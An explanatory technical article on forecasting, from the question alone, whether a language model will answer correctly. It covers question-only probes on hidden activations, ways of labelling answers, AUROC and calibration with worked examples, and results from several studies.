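# Predicting from the question alone whether a language model will answer correctly

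## What the prediction is and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reader who does not know the answer cannot tell them apart by the wording. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. According to the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), the field's earliest and most studied methods use the probabilities that the model gives to possible words.

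Predicting from the question alone is the same task with less information. Researchers record the numbers inside the model after it has processed the question but before it has written anything. They pass these numbers to a probe, a small classifier that learns to separate the questions the model goes on to get right from those it goes on to get wrong. Training the probe does not change the model. A probe of this kind is a question-only probe. An answer-reading probe uses the same kind of numbers, recorded after the model has written its answer.

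### How a model reads a prompt

A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the question and often instructions, a passage to consult or a few worked examples. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, which is why *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the vector as a communication channel shared by the layers.

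An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. A 100-token prompt to this model produces 3,600 activations, which contain more than nine million numbers. A question-only probe typically uses only one of these activations.

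A forward pass is one run through all of the model's layers. The model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, with all the tokens in parallel. After the last layer, it uses the final token's vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes first in the answer. Engineers call this stage prefill. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) separates it from the decode stage, in which the model feeds each new token back in and runs another pass to get the next one, until it produces a special token that ends the answer. The forecast needs only the pass over the prompt, whereas a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes, one after another.

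Attention in these models runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) states this formally: the activation at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. In "In which year was A. A. Milne born?", the activation at "year" would be the same if the question named someone else. The paper applies the rule to multiple-choice questions. If the answer options come before the passage they refer to, the activations on the options contain no information about the passage. Only the activation at the last prompt token can reflect the entire prompt.

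That token often comes after the question itself, because chat software wraps the user's words in a template that adds a few fixed tokens at the end. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows these endings for several model families. In Qwen2.5, one marker closes the user's turn and another opens the next, followed by the word "assistant" and a line break. The ending for DeepSeek-R1 includes a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. These tokens are the same for every question, but their activations can be quite different because attention brings in information from the question's text. Lugoloobi and colleagues try several of the template's tokens and keep the one that gives the best probe results, while Di Cicco always uses the last.

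There is some reason to expect the last prompt token's activation to carry a sign of success, because the model computes its first answer token from it. If the answer is a bare year, that first token is already part of the year, so much of the recall has to happen while the model processes the prompt. A long proof may begin with "Let", with nearly all the work still ahead, so the forecast has to rest on whatever the activation holds about the kind of problem. A probe on this one activation also has access to only part of what the answer will draw on. As *FlowSpec* (2025) explains, the model saves intermediate results for every prompt token and uses them at each later step.

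### Four different things to forecast

The simplest target to predict is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, which says the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882. There is nothing wrong with the question, and Milne is famous. Liang and colleagues point out that correctness is a property of the answer. Another model may get the year right, so the label for the same question can change from model to model.

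Some questions have no available answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so no model can work out the dose from the prompt. The label "unanswerable" is the same for every model because it describes the question alone. Adding the dog's weight would make this question answerable, but some questions can't be fixed by adding information. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses the example of cot(−540°). Models can return 0 for it, but the expression has no value because the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of that angle is zero.

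A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" assumes that power plants store current. They don't; the grid matches supply to demand in real time. The question comes from *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in the collection rest on a false assumption. Older classifications label such questions "unanswerable", but Yu and colleagues disagree because a good reply can correct the assumption. The power-plant question isn't missing any detail that the user could add, and it contains no obscure name. A model could have learned every relevant fact about the grid and still answer as if power plants stored current.

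Whether a named entity is unknown depends on what a particular model has stored. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares a question about the birth of the basketball player LeBron James with the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. A real but obscure player would separate the prediction targets more clearly, because he does have a birth year and the question assumes nothing false. Ferrando and colleagues label an entity "known" if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model may correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has no facts about, or miss one for an entity it has plenty of facts about. For example, a model could guess the obscure player's birth year correctly and still give the wrong year, 1892, for Milne,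 who is famous.

A probe trained to detect one of these conditions may be useless for another. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that it is unclear which forms of unanswerability share an internal representation. Du and Hu also treat impossible expressions, questions with missing evidence and false premises as separate categories, because the three differ in what makes the label true and in how a researcher builds matched pairs to test it.

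### Right once, or right how often

A single answer is scored 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The score therefore depends on the matching rule. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer, although a rule that compares characters accepts only one of them. Rules that compare meaning avoid this problem, but they often use a second language model as the judge, and it makes errors of its own. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues use to decide whether a reply declines to answer was accurate on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Researchers also have to decide how to score "I don't know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count it as incorrect, so a low score from their probe predicts that the model will either answer wrongly or say it doesn't know.

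Most models do not give a fixed answer to a fixed question. They usually sample: at each step they draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, or to some adjusted version of it, and the same prompt can lead to a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. The success rate is the probability that an answer drawn in this way is correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing *K* answers and taking the share that are right:

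*success rate ≈ (number of correct answers) / K*

Three right answers out of five give a rough estimate of 0.6 for the model's success rate on a question. If the true rate is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.22 with five answers and about 0.07 with fifty. Lugoloobi and colleagues draw fifty answers per question from their smaller models but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, where each answer takes more compute.

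A model can answer a question correctly under greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, even if most of its sampled answers are wrong. Suppose the answer is one token long, and the model gives probability 0.4 to the right token and 0.3 to each of two wrong ones. Greedy decoding is right every time, while sampling is right 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of five samples is right, known as pass@5, is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A probe trained to predict one of these three results does not predict the others.

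### Ranking and calibration

Most results in this field are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly than to a randomly chosen question it answers incorrectly.

Suppose a probe scores five questions before the model answers them. The model then gets three right, which the probe had scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong, which the probe had scored 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the correct answer has the higher score. The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are both higher than 0.6 and 0.2, so four pairs are in the right order. The 0.4 is higher than the 0.2 but lower than the 0.6, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which here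 is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

The curve in the name plots the share of correct cases above a threshold against the share of wrong cases above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Here the threshold passes two of the three correct cases, then a wrong one, then the third correct case, then the other wrong one. The area under the curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, which is again 5/6.

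A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes AUROC harder to inflate than the percentage of correct forecasts. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always forecasts success is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every question the same score, so all its pairs are ties. For success rates, which are not yes-or-no labels, Lugoloobi and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation instead. It compares two orderings of the same questions and ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

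Both measures depend only on how a probe ranks the questions, not on whether its scores are calibrated. If a probe is calibrated, the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions the probe scores at 0.8. The table below shows how two more probes, B and C, score the five questions.

| | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
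| Wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Average score (60% of answers are right) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

Probe B ranks the questions in the same order as probe A, so it has the same AUROC. But its scores, read as probabilities, imply a success rate of 96%, while the model's actual rate is 60%. A user who trusts any answer with a forecast above 0.9 would trust all five. Probe C has the opposite fault, which Liang and colleagues also describe. It gives every question the model's overall accuracy as its forecast, so it has no calibration error but does not distinguish questions the model will answer correctly from those it will not.

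The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Probe B's forecasts all fall between 0.9 and 1, so there is one gap, of 0.36. (Five questions are far too few to judge probe A this way.)

Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. Many probes do not produce probabilities; the score in *No Answer Needed*, for example, is a position along a line and can be negative. Lugoloobi and colleagues convert scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve using questions held back from training. As long as the curve rises, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test their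 scores against correctness, 81 report only measures of ranking, not calibration.

### What an early forecast can and cannot offer

Forecasting before generation takes less computation than estimating a success rate directly, which requires generating many complete answers. A probe adds only a small calculation to a forward pass that the model has to run anyway. The forecast also comes before any user has seen a wrong answer, so a system can still hand the question to a person, switch to another model or decline. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have these uses in mind for settings where unreliable output is expensive or dangerous.

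Because the forecast depends only on the question, it cannot distinguish between different answers to that question. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) gives an example with four sampled answers to each prompt, where a score computed from the prompt alone must be the same for all four. If two are right and two are wrong, the score cannot identify the right ones, so random sampling limits even an ideal early forecast. For the same reason, the forecast cannot detect a slip midway through a long calculation, though it can reflect how likely the question makes such slips.

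A low score also doesn't show why the model is likely to answer wrongly, and the right response depends on the reason. The model should ask the dog's owner for its weight, correct the person asking about power plants, and look up Milne's birth year in an encyclopaedia. It may do none of these things by itself, even when its activations contain the signal. Du and Hu use "the model knows" only as shorthand for a signal that a simple classifier can read from the activations, and they add that the model need not use that signal when it writes its answer.

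## Building a probe that reads only the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic made an early forecast of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained language models to output P(IK), the "probability that I know", which they define as the probability that the model answers a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1, meaning from its unadjusted probabilities.

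Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model for each training question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training set 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a value head to the model, an extra output that turns the activation at the last prompt token into a single number, and trained it to predict these labels. The training changed the whole model along with the head, so the P(IK) predictor is not strictly a probe. They also tried having the model state its confidence in words as a percentage, but their early experiments showed no major gains.

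The table shows how their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did on new questions. A question counts as known here if more than half of the sampled answers are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one that always predicts 0.5.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
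|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The first four rows are the training tasks, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia but often badly calibrated elsewhere, usually because it was too low. The clearest case is arithmetic, where the trivia-trained model ranked the questions very well but had a Brier score not much better than that of a constant 0.5.

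P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although the training questions included no source text. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It was 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

They also point out a weakness in the definition, and credit Owain Evans with the observation. A model that picks numbers at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time, so a high success rate does not always reflect knowledge. Some later work uses the name P(IK) for the measured success rate, without any trained predictor. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) calculates it from 20 sampled answers, which allows 21 possible values from 0/20 to 20/20.

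### Running the questions and grading the answers

Most later researchers leave the model unchanged and train only a small classifier, which takes little compute once the activations have been collected. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time on six models, most of it to collect activations. Training a probe then took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

Building the probe starts with questions that have known answers. The model should get a fair number right and a fair number wrong, because a probe cannot learn to recognize failure from a handful of examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose their datasets with this in mind. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck, and put three worked examples before each question so that the model would answer in a format that software can grade.

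The researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves the activations at one or more tokens. Di Cicco saves the last prompt token's activations at the top eight layers. For the study's 444 coding tasks, this comes to about nine million numbers.

Next, the model answers the questions under fixed settings, which affect what the probe learns to predict. For example, Di Cicco stops each answer at 1,024 tokens, so a probe trained on the resulting labels predicts success within that limit. A task that needs a longer program will probably count as a failure even if the model could have finished it.

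Grading is simple for code, which either passes its tests or does not. For trivia, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses substring matching, which looks for the reference answer inside the reply. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) also accepts a reply that does not contain the reference if it scores high enough on two automatic measures of similarity in wording and meaning. Occasional random grading mistakes only add noise to the labels, but systematic ones are worse because the probe learns to predict the grader's mistakes along with the model's.

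### Why a single greedy answer is a noisy label

The label that takes the least compute comes from scoring one greedy answer as right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that this is a poor proxy for the risk of error when a model samples its answers. Greedy decoding can be right on a question that the model usually gets wrong when it samples, so the label shows no risk. The label can also overstate the risk, when the most likely single answer is wrong but the model divides most of its probability among several acceptable phrasings of the right one.

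Repeating the greedy run does not help, since it gives the same answer each time. The gap between label and risk differs from question to question, and it need not be related to how risky the question is. Across a training set, it therefore acts as noise. (If the model will also decode greedily when people use it, the greedy label is the correct one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout, so each of their questions has one fixed outcome.)

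Sampling gives an estimate of the risk itself. Let *p* be the probability that a sampled answer is wrong, which is 1 minus the success rate. Draw *N* answers independently, and let *Zⱼ* be 1 if answer *j* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label is the error rate among the samples:

*ŷ = (1/N) Σⱼ Zⱼ*

Each *Zⱼ* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so:

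*E[ŷ] = (1/N) × Np = p*

The error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk. If someone repeated the sampling many times, the estimates would average out to *p*. To see how far a single estimate is likely to be off, note that each *Zⱼ* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*²:

*Var(ŷ) = Np(1 − p) / N² = p(1 − p) / N*

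*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)*

Miftakhova and Zaytsev use *N* = 10, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 for a question with a risk of 0.5 and about 0.09 for one with a risk of 0.1 or 0.9. A single sampled answer also gives an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is 0.5 at a risk of 0.5. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no unbiased estimate from the same *N* answers has a lower variance than the fraction that are wrong. This is because the count of wrong answers contains all the information in the sample about *p*.

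A probe can learn from these fractions directly. If *p̂* is the probe's forecast of the risk, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

*loss = −[ŷ log p̂ + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − p̂)]*

This loss equals the average loss over *N* copies of the question, each labeled right or wrong. The copies that Kadavath and colleagues used, 20 labeled right and 10 labeled wrong, therefore have the same effect as one copy with a success rate of 2/3.

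Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared the two kinds of label on five models and three datasets, using the same type of probe each time. Sampled error rates gave a higher AUROC than greedy labels in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 0.005 to 0.08, and made no difference in the other two. They did not help on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, where AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.744 to 0.570.

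More samples seem to help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, AUROC for the same model rose from 0.525 with three samples to 0.538 with five and 0.583 with ten, and for Llama-2-7B it rose from 0.575 to 0.591. But the same paper's main results list 0.655 for Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA with ten samples, so other settings can matter more than the number of samples.

Weighting each sampled answer by its probability made the labels slightly worse. Likely answers already appear more often in the sample, so the weighting counts their probability twice.

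### Three kinds of probe

The difference-of-means probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use is the simplest. It averages the activations of the questions the model got right (*μ₊*) and of those it got wrong (*μ₋*), and takes the direction from one average to the other. The score of a new activation *h* is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint *μ* between the two averages:

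*w = μ₊ − μ₋*

*score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model answers two questions correctly, with activations (3, 5) and (5, 3), and two wrongly, with activations (0, 1) and (2, −1). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so *w* is (3, 4), with length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 2). A new question with activation (4, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, −1). Its score is (1.5 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.1, slightly on the side of the correct answers. The four original activations score 2.7, 2.3, −2.3 and −2.7.

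This method ignores how the points scatter around their averages. In the example, the two entries add up to 8 for both right answers and to 1 for both wrong ones, so the direction (1, 1) separates the groups with no scatter at all. Logistic regression can find such a direction, because it adjusts the weights *w* and an offset *b* until the predicted probabilities fit the labels:

*p̂ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

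The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, fitted to the four points with almost no restriction on the weights, gives the direction (1, 1). The two probes make different predictions for a question at (6, −1). The difference-of-means probe gives it a score of −0.3 and predicts a wrong answer. Logistic regression predicts a right answer, because the entries add up to 5, which is above the halfway value of 4.5.

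Logistic regression needs some restriction on real data. Di Cicco trains on about 355 tasks at a time, with 2,560 numbers for each. With so many weights and so few examples, the classifier could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Di Cicco puts all the entries on the same scale, compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most, and adds a penalty for large weights. The configuration that tuning selected most often had the strongest penalty available. Lugoloobi and colleagues also use penalised logistic regression for right-or-wrong labels. For success rates they use ridge regression, which drops σ and minimises the squared error.

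Both of these probes usually take the activation of a single token. An attention probe takes all the prompt tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. It has a trainable vector *q*, which it compares with the activation *hⱼ* of every token *j*:

*αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)*

*p̂ = σ(w · Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ + b)*

The weights *αⱼ* add up to 1. If *q* · *h* is 1 for one token and 0 for two others, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If *q* is zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe works on a plain average.

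Miftakhova and Zaytsev report large gains from this design. On SQuAD, where each question is about a supplied paragraph, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.770 for Qwen2.5-7B with greedy labels, compared with 0.586 for a linear probe. But that linear probe is a weak baseline. It averages the last layer's activations over the whole prompt, most of which is the paragraph. The paragraph comes before the question, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the paragraph's activations contain no information about the question. The last layer is also rarely the best one to use. They do not test the more common design, a linear probe on the last prompt token at a middle layer, so part of the gap must come from the choice of baseline. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen2.5-3B, the attention probe did no better than chance (0.500), while the linear probe reached 0.639.

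Some researchers use more flexible classifiers. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) describes a small neural network that takes the activation at the last token of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the simplest probe because they wanted to know whether a single direction separates success from failure, and a flexible classifier's success would not have shown that.

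Mrykhin and Malykh instead insert a few trainable vectors into the prompt, usually at the beginning, and train them together with a linear probe while keeping the model's weights fixed. In eight of nine comparisons, this method's forecasts, made before the model answered, beat those of an ordinary linear probe that also had access to the answer. The method takes more compute. Training took about 85 minutes of GPU time on trivia for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 27 hours on word problems for a 32-billion-parameter one. The inserted vectors also change the activations of everything after them, so getting the model's normal answer requires processing the prompt a second time without them.

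### Choosing the layer and the token

Nobody knows in advance which activation will work best, so researchers fit a probe to each candidate and compare the probes on questions held back from training.

| Work | Token | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Last prompt token | 14 of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B), 22 of 28 (Qwen 2.5 7B), 76 of 80 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Last token before the answer | 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64 (Qwen3 0.6B, 8B and 32B; medians) |
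| Di Cicco | Last prompt token | 30 of 36 most often, with only 29 to 36 tried |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Best of the template tokens | 20 to 28 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 13 to 27 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | All prompt tokens, weighted | Usually a middle layer, with five depths tried |

The best layer is usually between the middle of the model and the end. Mrykhin and Malykh found that its position is more consistent across models when counted back from the end, with medians of 9, 11 and 11 layers from the last for their three models. The choice of layer often matters little. In Di Cicco's cross-validation, the average AUROC for the eight layers ranges only from 0.873 to 0.878. Di Cicco suggests that it declines slightly towards the end because the final layers turn to predicting the next token.

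The best layer to probe can depend on the type of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked layer 76 for Llama 3.3 70B because it worked best on trivia. On simple arithmetic, that layer gave an AUROC of 0.835, while layer 32 gave 0.979.

There is less evidence about which token to use. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues got their best results on three of four datasets from the token four places before the last, which in Qwen's template should be the marker that closes the user's turn. For GPT-OSS-20B, the last token gave the best results in 7 of 12 cases. They report that their probes are sensitive to this choice, so a researcher who always uses the last token may lose some accuracy.

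For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues choose among 1,120 possible probes, one for each combination of 28 layers, five template tokens and eight penalty strengths. The best-scoring probe will owe part of its score to luck, so its score on the questions used to choose it will be too high. Researchers therefore keep a third set of questions for testing and use it once, after all the choices are final. In 15 of the 19 cases that Lugoloobi and colleagues list, the test score was lower than the score on the questions used for selection.

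Some of the drops are large. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, AUROC on competition mathematics fell from 0.761 to 0.286. That test had only 30 questions and the model got 28 right, so AUROC was based on just 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and two badly ranked questions could account for the whole result. A small test set cannot explain the fall from 0.921 to 0.629 at the medium setting on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions.

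With only 444 tasks, Di Cicco could not spare a large test set and used nested cross-validation instead. One round works like this:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing.
2. Divide the remaining 80% into five parts. Train each combination of layer and penalty on four parts, score it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has been the fifth.
3. Take the combination with the best average score and retrain it on the full 80%.
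4. Test it once on the 20%.

Di Cicco repeats this 50 times with new random splits and averages the results. The best layer can change between repeats (it was layer 30 in 16 of them and layer 29 in 13), so the average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev, however, compared layers on the validation and test questions together to save time, which weakens their finding that middle layers work best.

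### How many questions a probe needs

A difference-of-means probe can work with little data because it only has to estimate two averages. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on random subsets of TriviaQA, ten times for each size. They report robust performance from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from all 48,540. Probes for larger models needed fewer examples. Probes for simple arithmetic needed the most, which they attribute to the variety of arithmetic errors.

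When each label needs several sampled answers, a fixed amount of compute can go toward more questions or more answers per question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive a two-part bound on the probe's error. One part depends only on the number of questions, *m*, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*mN*), where *N* is the number of answers per question. A thousand questions with ten answers each and ten thousand questions with one answer each have the same *mN*, but the first part should be smaller with ten thousand questions. By this reasoning, extra answers per question are worth sampling mainly when questions with reliable reference answers are scarce.

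### Turning scores into probabilities

Difference-of-means scores are not probabilities, and the probabilities from logistic regression may be badly calibrated on new questions. Platt scaling corrects either kind of score by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, in the curve σ(*a* × score + *b*). Isotonic regression, the main alternative, allows any curve that never falls, so it can fit irregular shapes but can also overfit a small sample.

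Results are mixed on whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression works better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that judge medical statements, a different task from forecasting whether a model will answer correctly. Their average expected calibration error was 0.341 before correction, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. Although the probes ranked the statements well, all but one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style stayed above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) corrects confidence scores based on word probabilities for mathematics. In that paper, isotonic regression often gave the larger improvement, and as few as 50 held-out examples helped substantially.

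Calibration also depends on what counts as the outcome. If a model's success rate on a question is 0.6 and the probe forecasts exactly 0.6, the forecast could not be better. Scored against single answers, however, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, nearly as bad as always saying 0.5. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove the general rule:

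*expected Brier score against single answers = Brier score against success rates + average of p(1 − p)*

The last term comes from the randomness of sampling, and no forecast made from the question can remove it. Yang and colleagues therefore score forecasts against success rates, which they estimate from 100 answers per question. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.05.

One probe averages the last prompt token's activations over all layers, which avoids having to choose a layer. It was compared with two baselines that question the model before it answers. The first asks the model how likely it is to succeed, and the second asks whether it can answer and takes the probability it gives to "Yes". Isotonic regression corrects both. The probe had the lowest Brier score on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and on five of seven for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b it won on none, and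 the corrected stated confidence beat it on six and tied on the other. A low Brier score can also mean that the questions are very hard. If a model gets 2% of questions right, a constant forecast of 0.02 has a Brier score below 0.02 without distinguishing any question from another.

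## Forecasting errors on factual questions

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues used a small neural network to forecast whether Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, would answer correctly before it answered. They tested the forecasts on question answering, translation, summarisation and a dozen other kinds of task. The forecasts were right 84% of the time on average, with 77% on translation, 83% on question answering and 96% on converting numbers. When Ji and colleagues asked the model whether it could answer accurately, its output was nearly always yes.

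The labels made this task easier than it would be in practice. Three automatic measures compared each response with a reference answer, and a response was labeled only if all three agreed that it was good or bad. This excluded half-right answers, which are presumably the hardest to forecast. The network also did badly on unfamiliar tasks. After training on question answering, it was 73% accurate on new question-answering datasets and 65% on translation. After training on translation, it was 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than guessing.

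In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained the network to distinguish 2020 BBC headlines, which Llama 2 had probably seen in training, from headlines published in 2024, after Llama 2's release. The network was about 80% accurate. The researchers matched the two groups for length and general meaning, but the later headlines could still contain names and events that reveal the year.

### A direction learned from trivia

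Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a single direction learned from trivia also predicts errors on other kinds of question. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained a difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and then applied it without retraining to five other datasets. Three are factual and cover the birth years of notable people ("What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born?"), the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The other two cover simple arithmetic and school math word problems (GSM8K).

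The direction was compared with two alternatives, a text-only predictor and the model's stated confidence. The text-only predictor uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn the question's wording into 3,072 numbers. A logistic regression trained on TriviaQA then uses those numbers to predict whether each model will answer correctly. Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when asked how likely it is to answer correctly, and it needs no training. The table shows the AUROC for three of the six models.

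| Model and method | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | | | |
| Direction | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Text-only predictor | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | | | |
| Direction | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
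| Text-only predictor | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.513 |
| **Mistral 7B** | | | | | | |
| Direction | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Text-only predictor | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| Stated confidence | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.525 |

For five of the six models, the direction had a higher AUROC on the city questions than on the trivia questions it was derived from. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, so this difference does not mean the direction is a better probe for cities than for trivia. A dataset that contains both capitals and villages is easier to rank than one whose questions are all about equally hard.

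The direction also transferred well to simple arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. The questions range from "What is 5 plus 2?" to products of three-digit numbers, so a score that only separates small sums from large products would also have a high AUROC.

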